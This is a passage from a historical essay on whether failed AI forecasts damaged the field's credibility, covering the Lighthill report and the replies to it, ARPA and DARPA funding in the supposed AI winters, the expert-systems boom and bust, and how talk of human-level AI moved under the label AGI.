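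Between these two, Lighthill placed a "bridge" activity that he called building robots. He used "robot" for any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including chess programs and programs that moved imaginary blocks around a table.

Lighthill accepted automation and brain research because their aims were clear and both had some respectable achievements. One such achievement was Dendral, a program that used a large store of chemical knowledge to work out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. He thought the bridge between them could justify its cost only by helping the other two, and that it was failing to do so.

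Lighthill's main technical argument was that general-purpose methods failed because of the combinatorial explosion, and that programs worked well only when people supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. He applied this even to the program he most admired, Terry Winograd's, which could discuss a table of blocks in English. A large computer was only just powerful enough for a slow conversation about the blocks, so Lighthill doubted that the method would work for a much larger subject.

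Lighthill's verdict also depended on his definitions. If people build robots only to help automation and brain science, the work gets no credit for discovering general principles of intelligence. Agar notes the irony that Michie himself had drawn the field as a dumbbell in a 1965 report for the council, with a question mark on the bridge between its two ends. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his picture of AI, directly or indirectly, from Michie's.

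### The letters about the year 2000

In a section called "Past disappointments," Lighthill wrote that most researchers admitted to being disappointed, because the hopes they had when they entered the field around 1950 or 1960 were still far from fulfilled. Some publicized predictions had gone further than most researchers expected, and he said the "lamentable failure" of those predictions had added to the researchers' embarrassment. Lighthill was an influential outsider who had noticed both the forecasts and their failure, but unlike Dreyfus, he did not name the forecasters or list the deadlines they had missed.

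Lighthill considered leaving the old forecasts out of his assessment. Some researchers freely admitted that they had once been naive about robots and said they now knew what was realistic, so it might have been fairer to judge them by their results alone. He decided that comparing those results with the old forecasts was probably justified because some people were still making "wild predictions."

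Lighthill cited letters from "able and respected scientists" who told him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s. They also wrote of "machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence by the year 2000." He responded that one may be wise to "compare the predictions of the past against performance" when faced with such predictions in 1972.

Lighthill did not name the letter writers. He used writings or comments from about 50 people, including I. J. Good, whose latest estimate for an ultraintelligent machine was about 1994, but nothing in the report connects Good to the letters.

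The forecast of superhuman machines by 2000 could not yet have failed, because its deadline was 28 years away. Lighthill trusted it less because earlier forecasts like it had failed, and he said so in a report meant to guide funding.

The inference was reasonable, because when forecasts of one kind keep failing, a new one deserves less trust unless the forecaster has a better reason than before. Lighthill also said people should consider the prospects for the new predictions, and he proposed chess as a test. After 25 years of work, some of it paid for by large computer companies, the best programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club. He thought even this modest skill came mainly from the people who had written the rules for judging positions. He concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever."

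Lighthill was right to doubt the dates, since the 1980s and the year 2000 both passed without such machines. He was less reliable about particular tasks. He called computer recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach," but it later became routine.

But Lighthill was discounting forecasts rather than warnings. In his summary, the letter writers found the possibilities "awe-inspiring," and he mentioned no fear that people would lose control. He did not discuss whether a superhuman machine would be dangerous. His report is therefore good evidence that failed forecasts lowered trust in new ones, but not that this distrust spread to warnings.

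Lighthill also considered any speculation about the period after 2000 too uncertain to mention or to use in decisions about research. He would therefore have excluded a warning about superhuman machines in 2030 even if the founders' earlier forecasts had been correct and a computer had become world chess champion in 1967.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, answered the argument from forecasts most directly. He said that the failure of some of the "wilder forecasts" was irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. He added that it would be remarkable if a handful of scientists had needed only 25 years to match the product of a million years of human evolution. The computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones later made a similar point about the small number of people working on AI. She wrote in *Comments on Martin Lam's Article* that Cambridge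 had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology as in AI, and that people judging AI's progress paid too little attention to this.

Sutherland was right that a bad forecast does not make a good program worse, but Lighthill was also using the old forecasts to judge new ones, and they were relevant to that. Sutherland's defense of British AI was lukewarm. He thought that Britain had little first-class basic research in the field, that much of the work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that spending a large sum such as £1 million immediately would be a mistake.

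John McCarthy conceded more about the forecasts in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that inventors of general schemes for intelligence, including Simon and Newell's General Problem Solver, had sometimes published predictions of what computers would achieve and when, and that they had been mistaken. He said it would be "a great relief" to other researchers if such people expressed their hopes more guardedly. This supports Lighthill's claim that a few people's forecasts had embarrassed their colleagues.

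McCarthy's chess bet with David Levy ran until 1978, and he said that losing it would disappoint but not greatly surprise him. He did not see how anyone could set a date by which the field should be disappointed if programs had not reached master level.

His main objection was that Lighthill's categories left out AI's own subject. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so researchers can study how to solve such problems without building a useful product or a model of the brain. He also thought the aircraft example was misleading, because the landing system had radio signals to guide it and a runway guaranteed to be clear, while landing on a dirt strip with potholes and cows would require AI.

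Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. The bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, which engineers use to test aerodynamic theory. In the same way, he said, researchers used robots to test theories of intelligence. This is probably the best answer to Lighthill's classification, which ignores that scientific purpose. But Michie admitted that the theory was still at "a primitive stage," so the council would have been funding a science that barely existed.

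Michie also complained that Lighthill had not asked leading American researchers for their views, although the United States supported at least 20 times as much work as Britain. According to Michie, Lighthill listed McCarthy and Minsky among his sources only because he had read their work.

Roger Needham of Cambridge's computer laboratory largely agreed with Lighthill but objected to making policy for AI as a whole. He called the term "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. He thought that refusing to support any of them would be disastrous because it would penalize sound projects, and that giving them all privileged access to money would be equally disastrous. His argument counts against discounting claims about everything called AI to the same degree.

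Longuet-Higgins took Lighthill's side against Michie, the head of the department he had joined. He valued AI programs mainly as precise theories of human thought, whose defects become obvious as soon as someone runs them, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for this work. He ended by warning that automation developed without regard to cognitive science would probably "inflict multiple injuries on human society." So a scientist could reject the case for robots and still worry about harm from technology, though Longuet-Higgins did not mean harm from superhuman machines.

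### The debate on television

In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and Gregory at the Royal Institution in London for a BBC program. The program listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, opens with predictions that robots would compete with people by 2000 and "even outstrip" them, followed by the question of whether "these dreams" are fading. According to the listing, Lighthill was very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers.

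In his notes for the event, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy replied that making machines as intelligent as people might take a long time, and asked why the field should be called a failure after 25 years. This is a good objection to writing off AI permanently, but it does not make the forecasts for 2000 more credible.

McCarthy also planned to defend chess as AI's fruit fly, a simple subject convenient for experiments, and to ask whether Lighthill would do genetics on elephants. In another note, he responded to the report's speculation that men might build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth, suggesting that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyze the decision to have a hydrodynamicist judge AI.

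### Practical research as the main motive

Agar argues that the report grew out of Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. For example, according to an obituary that Agar cites, Lighthill delayed an important 1952 paper on noise from air flow by 16 months so that he could rewrite it for engine designers.

This helps explain why Lighthill favored work with a clear field of application and rejected the bridge. If Agar is right, Lighthill would probably have criticized robot building even if Simon and the other founders had never published dated forecasts. The failed forecasts gave him another argument but may have made little difference to his conclusion.

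Michie liked projects with industrial uses and had helped start a company to sell software based on his department's programming language, which fits this explanation poorly. Agar asks whether Lighthill was unaware of this or chose to disregard it.

### British funding after the report

Lighthill made no detailed recommendations about spending, and the published version omits his comments on particular British research. The council also had opposing advice from a panel of computer professionals, which in 1972 had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence.

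Even so, Bushell says that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. The online introduction to the report and its replies describes a "massive loss of confidence" among leading academics and at the council that lasted almost a decade. Neither account gives figures for the cuts. Haigh points out that it is also unclear how far the report affected funding abroad.

Research continued on a smaller scale. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974 and did influential work on computer vision. Lighthill, who was not a neutral judge, maintained that the changes after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish.

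Official support began to return in 1982. That September the council, by then called the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems," programs that apply a large store of knowledge about a subject. It accepted the meeting's findings, which became part of the Alvey program, a national effort in computing research. In October, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh, the university at the center of the original dispute. Needham made this recommendation despite having largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973.

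The new name avoided the words "artificial intelligence," and the emphasis on detailed knowledge matched Lighthill's explanation of why some programs had succeeded. The council could therefore support AI again without accepting the forecasts of superhuman machines that he had rejected.

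## Did broken promises make AI funding collapse?

Many histories treat Britain's cuts after the Lighthill report as the start of an "AI winter," a period of reduced funding and interest that also reached the United States. The usual account describes two winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another beginning around 1987. In this account, researchers promised too much both times, disappointed their sponsors and lost their funding. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, repeats this account and concludes that researchers should be careful about what they claim about today's language models.

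Funding is a good place to look for a loss of credibility, because sponsors heard the promises, saw the results and could stop paying. But they could also stop for other reasons, and historians disagree about when they did. Muehlhauser points out that Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called roughly 1975 to 1985 its "boomtimes." Those years include nearly all of the supposed first AI winter.

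### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Thomas Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. He thinks online summaries, including Wikipedia's, have done more than scholarly history to establish the idea that there was one. To test it, he looked up the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew by about 19 percent a year before the Lighthill report and by more than 20 percent a year after it. Total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

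Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English texts. The term "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. Its use had stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period people usually describe as a golden age for the field.

Haigh presents the figures as a first step. They are strong evidence that people did not lose interest in AI during the 1970s, but weak evidence about funding, which neither source measures. A group can gain members while leading laboratories lose grants, and an author can mention AI to attack it.

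Haigh argues that people remember a winter because a few laboratories felt any slowdown most. ARPA (later DARPA) had informally awarded large contracts to MIT, Stanford and a few others, so they had the most to lose when it attached conditions. Their researchers and graduates were also the most likely to give keynote talks and write memoirs. At the main international AI conference in 1977, which drew nearly 1,000 people, six of the nine invited papers came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, or people whom Simon or his student Edward Feigenbaum had taught.

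### Translation and neural networks

The clearest case of failed promises leading to funding cuts came before the supposed first AI winter. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a committee, ALPAC, to investigate progress in machine translation. In 1966 it reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would do so soon. According to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then canceled all its funding for translation projects.

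The committee's chairman, John Pierce, had been McCarthy's opponent in the 1961 panel discussion, so he was a skeptic years before the report. The sponsors' distrust was also limited to translation. ARPA kept funding AI at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) opened an AI center with ARPA support in the year of the report.

Neural network research lost its funding for a different reason. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple networks could not perform certain tasks, such as responding only when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single artificial neuron gives the inputs weights, a and b, and responds if the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold, t. To respond to either input alone, it needs a > t and b > t. To not respond when both are off, it needs t ≥ 0. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which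 is at least t, so the neuron wrongly responds when both inputs are on.

Two researchers who favored the rival symbolic approach proved mathematically that perceptrons had a limit, and Russell and Norvig say that money for neural-network research soon dwindled to almost nothing. The publicity that Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron received in 1958 may have made this limit more embarrassing, but the damage came from the proof rather than from a missed deadline.

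### What changed at ARPA

ARPA was already under pressure to show results before most of the famous AI forecasts had failed. Steven Lukasik, who directed the agency in the early 1970s, recalled in an interview for DARPA (2007) that by 1967 it had done good work but almost none of it had reached the armed services. The director who arrived that November had heard that people were seriously discussing abolishing the agency. Lukasik was describing ARPA as a whole, which spent about $250 million a year, mostly on things other than AI.

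Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. The National Research Council dates the amendment to November 1969, while Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973. Both attribute it to fears during the Vietnam War that the military had too much influence over universities, not to disappointment with AI. Even if a chess program had won the world championship by the date Simon predicted, it would have had trouble meeting the amendment's requirement.

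Also in 1969, Lawrence Roberts became head of ARPA's computing office and gave AI a formal program with its own budget line. That made the spending easier for the Pentagon and Congress to question.

Doubts about AI itself played a part from 1973. The Lighthill report led the Defense Department to set up a panel on ARPA's AI program. The panel included leading AI researchers but raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. According to the National Research Council, Lighthill's report and the panel's led ARPA to shift money out of robotics, which hurt SRI, which had built the robot Shakey. The AI researcher Saul Amarel disagreed, saying of Lighthill's report that "it didn't affect this country."

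George Heilmeier, an electronics researcher who became DARPA's director in late 1974, asked for more accountability. In an interview for DARPA (2007), he said that some universities felt entitled to the agency's money and that one visitor told him his job was to hand it over without asking questions. Heilmeier required every project to explain how long it would take, what it would cost, how to test its progress and what difference success would make to national security. Someone studying the general principles of intelligence would have struggled to answer, even if they had never made a forecast. Heilmeier also had to "fight for every dollar," because many in Congress wanted to cut defense spending.

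The National Research Council reports that ARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much." By 1975 the agency had spent more than $50 million on AI. That spring its leaders planned to keep the AI budget level for the next year while making it cover more applied work. American consumer prices roughly doubled during the 1970s, so a level budget bought less each year, and basic research had to share it with applied work. Researchers used to growth could easily have felt that they were in an AI winter.

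The best testimony for the standard story comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes. Moravec remembered researchers caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration." Their first promises to ARPA had been much too optimistic, but they felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. He said ARPA felt duped and wanted to teach some of them a lesson, and that contracts worth $2 million a year shrank "to almost nothing."

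Moravec's account and the National Research Council's can both be right if ARPA cut particular contracts and spent the money on other AI work. But neither gives yearly funding totals for the 1970s, so we can't calculate from them how much money AI lost or what share of the loss came from broken promises.

ARPA's speech program shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Roberts started it in 1971, against the advice of another committee chaired by Pierce, and committed $3 million a year for five years. He wanted a computer that understood 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, who included Newell, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, from a few speakers in a quiet room. Five years later, a Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY came close to this goal and may have exceeded it, but nobody had agreed beforehand on how to run the tests. Some of ARPA's managers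 thought the program had failed, and the agency canceled the five-year continuation Roberts had intended. J. C. R. Licklider, who had returned in the 1970s to run the computing office, later said the project met its main objectives but lacked a "conspicuously good demonstrable device."

The researchers may have kept their promise and still lost the money. ARPA began demanding military usefulness before it became disappointed with AI, and the demand affected other fields too. Failed promises probably did more to determine which AI projects suffered than to start the funding cuts.

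### The boom of the 1980s

Large amounts of money returned for expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as rules. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that led to it and asked the specialist what to change.

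The best-known example was XCON, which started with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for computers into instructions for the factory. Its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, claimed that XCON and a related program saved more than $40 million a year. According to Russell and Norvig, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Governments also spent heavily. Japan announced its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1981, with $500 million for new computers and AI software. The United States responded in 1983 by announcing DARPA's Strategic Computing, a ten-year, billion-dollar program to build an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. Garvey puts Britain's Alvey program at $500 million and the European ESPRIT program at $1.5 billion over five years, though both also covered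 areas of computing outside AI.

Figures from the National Research Council show how quickly American government spending on AI research grew, in millions of dollars:

| Year | All federal AI research | Basic research only | DARPA's share of basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 105.6 | 44.1 | 21.6 |
| 1985 | 157.1 | 63.1 | 34.1 |
| 1986 | 252 | 81.5 | 41 |
| 1987 | 257 | 85.5 | 44 |
| 1988 | 274 | 86 | 36 |

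In a 1983 review of Feigenbaum's book about the Japanese project, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum reminded readers that American AI leaders had described the same ambitions as nearly achieved a quarter century earlier. He was referring to Simon and Newell. The boom continued despite his reminder, and federal spending on AI research more than doubled between 1984 and 1986.

The new promises were narrower than the old ones. Muehlhauser concludes that the hype was mainly about commercially useful programs for particular tasks. A search for forecasts of human-level AI published by individuals between 1971 and 1992 found only three. All three extrapolated from the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

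One exception was Doug Lenat's Cyc, a project to give a computer everyday knowledge. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of it would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn everything else by reading. But a company buying an expert system to configure computers was not paying for anything like that, and it could be disappointed without having any view about superhuman machines.

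### The 1984 panel

Some researchers expected the boom to end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it with his worst case, a backlash against AI about five years later, after Strategic Computing had collapsed, Japan had given up and every startup had failed. He thought this unlikely, but said that some people called it the "AI Winter," after the "nuclear winter" that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

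Roger Schank, also of Yale, described how funding might collapse. Large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups produced less than expected, company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the secretary of defense. Schank considered the press and public opinion irrelevant.

He also admitted to a broken promise. Ten years earlier, when a colleague told him he was promising too much, he had answered that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." Yet someone from ARPA had recently complained to him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on.

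John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointed people would withdraw their support. He thought a customer whose program helped, but less than he had hoped, would simply become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA agreed that sponsors tolerate failure. He had spent about three years at a Navy electronics command, where practically every computing project ran into trouble, but the government kept buying because there were enough important successes. He expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would probably increase.

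Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, told the panel that the public had exaggerated fears as well as exaggerated hopes. He had heard fears about surveillance, lost jobs and a rigid, dehumanized society, and he urged researchers to take them seriously. In his experience at least, the public still worried about computers after years of unfulfilled AI promises.

Later accounts have changed the story. A 2010s version of the encyclopedia article *AI winter* credits the warning to Schank and Minsky, but Minsky was not one of the panel's six speakers. It also describes a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, whereas Schank's version left out the press.

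### The slump after 1987

The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built for AI programs, collapsed in 1987. A major cause was ordinary competition. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run the same kind of software for much less money.

Expert systems had deeper problems: they were unreliable near the limits of their knowledge, could not learn, and cost a lot to keep up to date. By 1989, according to Communications of the ACM, Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, a team few other companies could afford. Even an accurate program might not save much labor. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which is only a small part of a doctor's job.

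Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas that many people doubted, and both reached the market through startups with close ties to universities. The database companies thrived because customers kept finding their products useful. The comparison suggests that ambitious claims alone don't ruin a technology, and that expert systems would have lost many customers even with more modest advertising.

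At DARPA, the work on speech went well, but other parts of Strategic Computing disappointed. The agency gave up on the autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, then shifted to high-performance computing for problems such as weather prediction. General budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed, so here too failed promises were not the only cause.

The available figures show that funding declined but did not collapse immediately. Total federal funding for AI research was still rising in 1988, although DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell by 18 percent that year. Between 1991 and 1996, the DARPA budget that included basic AI research fell from $35 million to $22 million a year. But that budget also covered other subjects, and a separate applied program in intelligent systems and software received about $60 million in 1995.

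Interest in the subject fell for much longer, and by 2010 books and other texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Because of this decline, the opposite of what he found for the 1970s, Haigh regards the later slump as the real AI winter. Even then, the number of AI-related patents issued each year in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because the rules on patenting software had changed. AI funding in South Korea also rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

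John McDermott was too optimistic about customers' patience, though Ohlander was right that government money would keep growing for a few years. Good evidence links failed promises to lost money for machine translation after 1966 and for expert systems after 1987. The link is plausible for individual contracts in the 1970s, but the evidence doesn't show that AI funding as a whole collapsed then, let alone that broken promises caused a collapse.

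In the best-supported cases, sponsors and customers were reacting to products and projects they had paid for. There is no comparable evidence that anyone cut funding because a computer had failed to become world chess champion by 1967 or to match human intelligence. DARPA committed its $1 billion to Strategic Computing 16 years after the chess deadline.

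## Did AI researchers stop talking about human-level machines?

Lost funding is only one sign of lost credibility. Researchers can keep their grants and still stop discussing machines that match or surpass people. That could hurt warnings about such machines more than a budget cut would, because the public mostly hears about technical dangers from people who know the technology. Muehlhauser thinks experts discussed human-level AI less after about 1973 partly because they had learned from the failure of the early forecasts. But we can't tell from a lack of publications whether researchers stopped expecting such machines or were embarrassed to mention them.

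### Textbooks, forecasts and surveys

Textbooks are the best published evidence, because students learn from them what a field is for. The anthology used in early AI courses opened with Turing's 1950 paper, which proposed that a machine counts as intelligent if a judge exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, Haigh says the Turing test and the dream of humanlike machines vanished from textbooks once the early predictions proved embarrassing. His examples are textbooks by Patrick Winston (1977) and Elaine Rich (1983). Winston gave AI's goals as making computers more useful and understanding "the principles which make intelligence possible." Rich defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people, for the moment, do better. (The column prints "machines" where she must have meant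 "people.") She said her definition avoided philosophical disputes about the words "artificial" and "intelligence."

These definitions are more modest than Simon's 1957 speech, but they still include his goal. Work under Rich's definition would end only when people no longer did anything better than computers. That is human-level AI, though the definition doesn't use the term or set a date. The definitions also came from inside the field. Winston was the longtime director of MIT's AI laboratory, and Rich had just earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where Simon and Newell taught. Eight people wrote the seven AI textbooks that Haigh found from 1971 to 1977, and all of them held degrees from MIT or Stanford, according to Communications of the ACM.

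Some AI researchers still discussed human-level machines in the 1990s and 2000s. Nils Nilsson's 1998 textbook used the Turing test to define the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, and Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What*, found that the test continued to influence debate about what AI should do. But the aim that the founders had set for the whole field had become something like a specialty. In a 1996 statement of the field's strategy, Doyle and his co-authors listed building systems that replicate features of human cognition under cognitive modeling, one of ten research areas.

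Counts of forecasts are weaker evidence. One search found just five forecasts of human-level AI by the earliest AI scientists and only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. If the first five all date from 1957 to 1970, the two periods are 14 and 22 years long. At a steady rate of publication, each of the eight forecasts would have had a 22-in-36 chance of falling in the later period, and three or fewer would have fallen there about 16 percent of the time. The drop could therefore be luck, but the field had grown several times larger by the late 1970s, which makes three forecasts look low for its size.

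The count also leaves out McCarthy's 1977 estimate of five to 500 years, and Minsky repeated a version of it to the press in 1981. Two of the founders were still willing to discuss human-level machines with reporters, as long as they didn't have to commit to a date.

After Michie's 1972 survey, the next one that Muehlhauser knows of that asked experts when human-level AI would arrive was in 2005. Experts' unwillingness to answer probably doesn't explain the 33-year gap, since Michie had found dozens of computer scientists who would. It seems that hardly anyone thought the answers were worth collecting.

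### What researchers wrote at the time

Drew McDermott, who later opened the 1984 panel on a possible AI winter, gave the clearest early testimony about embarrassment. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability" and therefore of "crackpottery." When critics said the field had crossed that border, researchers responded with dignity and wrapped themselves in "the cloak of Science." In private, they were proud of exploring weird ideas, which he considered the only way to make progress.

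McDermott was writing in the newsletter of the AI researchers' own association, so he had little reason to flatter the field or to run it down for outsiders. He describes a real difference between what his colleagues said in public and what they said among themselves. But he also says that AI had "always" been on the border of respectability, and if that is true, the deadlines that passed in 1967 can't have put it there.

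Some of the contempt for AI had nothing to do with forecasts. Nilsson once asked Edsger Dijkstra, one of the most admired computer scientists of the period, for his opinion of the field. In *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson*, Dijkstra replied that automatic theorem proving was a respectable branch. He called the work on recognition and games "absolutely irrelevant" because it had not revealed better ways for people to use their own minds, an objection that would hold even if a computer had become chess champion by the predicted date.

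Winston did connect the field's caution with its past. In a 1982 *Fortune* interview that Muehlhauser quotes, he said "we're being whipsawed by our history." He said that when money was scarce, researchers had been trapped into exaggerating more and more, and he feared that the new fashion for AI would raise romantic hopes and end in disappointment again.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later ran the same MIT laboratory, gave technical reasons for caution in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine (Brooks, 1988). He doubted that there was a single key to intelligence, which he called a vast collection of simpler processes that researchers would have to unlock one by one over years and decades. He still thought the work would lead to "truly intelligent computers and robots."

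In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks wrote that nobody talked about replicating the full range of human intelligence any more and that "we see a retreat into specialized subproblems." But he also mentioned "the dreamers still in the field," who felt that all the pieces would one day fall into place, so some researchers were evidently still talking about it. Brooks himself thought human-level intelligence was "too complex and little understood" for anyone to divide it correctly into pieces yet. The word "dreamers" suggests some condescension, but the reason he gives concerns the problem, not anyone's reputation.

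Other writing from the 1980s supports that. In *Machinery of the Mind*, the journalist George Johnson, who attended the 1984 convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), describes its members as people who believe that intelligence can be moved from the brain into machines. In 1987 the mathematician Jack Schwartz, a sometime critic of AI, wrote that if artificial intelligences were possible at all, early successes could quickly lead to superintelligences, which would create "a new economics, a new sociology, and a new history." Nilsson (2010) quotes the passage alongside Good's 1965 argument in his history of the field.

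By the 1990s some older researchers were complaining that their colleagues had abandoned the goal of human-level machines. Nilsson wrote in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that the field had moved from general-purpose programs to "performance programs" with narrow expertise. He thought the field was about to turn back toward general, humanlike programs, which would use the specialized ones as tools, as people do. In 2005 he proposed measuring progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. McCarthy wrote in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing results had led many people to "mistakenly redefine AI." Their definitions left people to do some of the work that a human-level program would have to do itself.

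These complaints are good evidence that most researchers were working on something else, but they do little to show that the subject was taboo, since *Eye on the Prize* appeared in AI Magazine, the AAAI's own journal. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of a research institute in Florida, publicly took the other side and rejected human-level AI as a goal altogether. They pointed out that "human cognition is not in short supply," that programs already beat people at many tasks, and that airplanes fly without imitating birds.

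### What they remembered later

Recollections deserve less weight than these documents. Nilsson remembered proposing general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s to sponsors who asked, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" Sponsors with specific problems to solve were seldom satisfied with the answer that it was supposed to be general-purpose. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled finding MIT's laboratory in "explosive growth" as a freshman in 1974. By the time he joined it as a graduate student, he said, the problems looked harder and the simple demonstrations had turned out to be no more than simple demonstrations. Nilsson was describing trouble with funding and Hillis the difficulty of the problems, and neither mentioned shame.

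Nilsson also made the most direct statement about shame, which Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of superhuman machines. Nilsson says that concern for "respectability" had a stultifying effect on some AI researchers. He had heard them say that people used to criticize AI for its "flossiness," and that having made solid progress, they should not risk losing their respectability. He thought this led them to concentrate on aids to human thinking and avoid human-level intelligence. Bostrom adds that Minsky, McCarthy and Winston had voiced similar feelings.

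The credibility hypothesis depends on this mechanism, but the account is hearsay. Nilsson names nobody and gives the gist of several conversations. All four men also wanted younger researchers to share their generation's ambitions, so they had a reason to prefer thinking that people were afraid of the goal rather than that people considered it a bad one.

### New names for old work

In 1984 McDermott imagined that after a collapse everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects, and some people did. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in the 1990s sellers offered the basic idea of expert systems under the name "business logic." Some corporate AI groups also carried on under other names. People had reason to avoid the AI label. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award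 from 1995 to 2010.

Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher who wrote a popular history of the field, said that many experts in machine learning would be "surprised and possibly irritated" to hear their work called AI, because to them AI was a long list of failed ideas. Machine learning, which includes neural networks, means getting a program to improve from examples instead of having a person write its rules.

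But many of these people had never left AI, because AI researchers had shut them out. Winston's textbook did not mention neural networks, and Rich dismissed them in two sentences. Researchers who studied neural networks worked in psychology and engineering departments. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek argues that pattern recognition researchers had been a largely separate community since the 1950s. IBM's speech recognition group of the 1970s did not consider its work AI either, though ARPA had classed its own speech program as AI. The IBM group, whose director joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist, relied on statistics from huge collections of text.

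Renaming was not new either. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the original name a marketing term. On this account, McCarthy and his co-authors needed a phrase in 1955 that would cover their various interests and appeal to a funder, while keeping their distance from Wiener's cybernetics. If people chose "artificial intelligence" for its appeal, it is unsurprising that they dropped it when it lost that appeal. The change is much better evidence of the label's value than of whether anyone still hoped to build a human-level machine.

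### A separate label for the original goal

In the 2000s, by contrast, a small group added the word "general" to "artificial intelligence." The Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, which was chaired by the researcher Ben Goertzel and sponsored conferences and workshops, used the term "artificial general intelligence," or AGI. According to Nilsson, one of the institute's websites explained that "general" marked a contrast with most mainstream AI, which dealt with very specialized abilities. An early text, The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence*, likewise contrasts general ability with face recognition, expert systems and search algorithms, and says that a general intelligence can acquire a virtually unlimited range of new specialized skills. Haigh credits Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, with popularizing the term.

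The founders of AI had wanted the whole field to pursue human-level machines, but that goal was now pursued under a separate name, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and at separate meetings. Nilsson, who was sympathetic, said AGI meant somewhat the same as his own term, "human-level AI."

Researchers who kept away from these meetings in 2006 may have been put off by the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions rather than Simon's from 1957. Kurzweil had predicted that machines would begin improving themselves at a runaway pace in 2045. Goertzel was also research director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which took its name from this idea of runaway improvement. Nilsson found some of Kurzweil's predictions outlandish and reported that the whole idea had "provoked much derision."

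People outside universities had more freedom to talk about human-level machines. In March 2005 Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer, announced a company that would use brain research to achieve human-level AI, and newspapers across the country reported it. The computer scientist Peter Kassan, writing in Skeptic magazine, attributes the coverage to the wealth and respect Hawkins had gained from his invention. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

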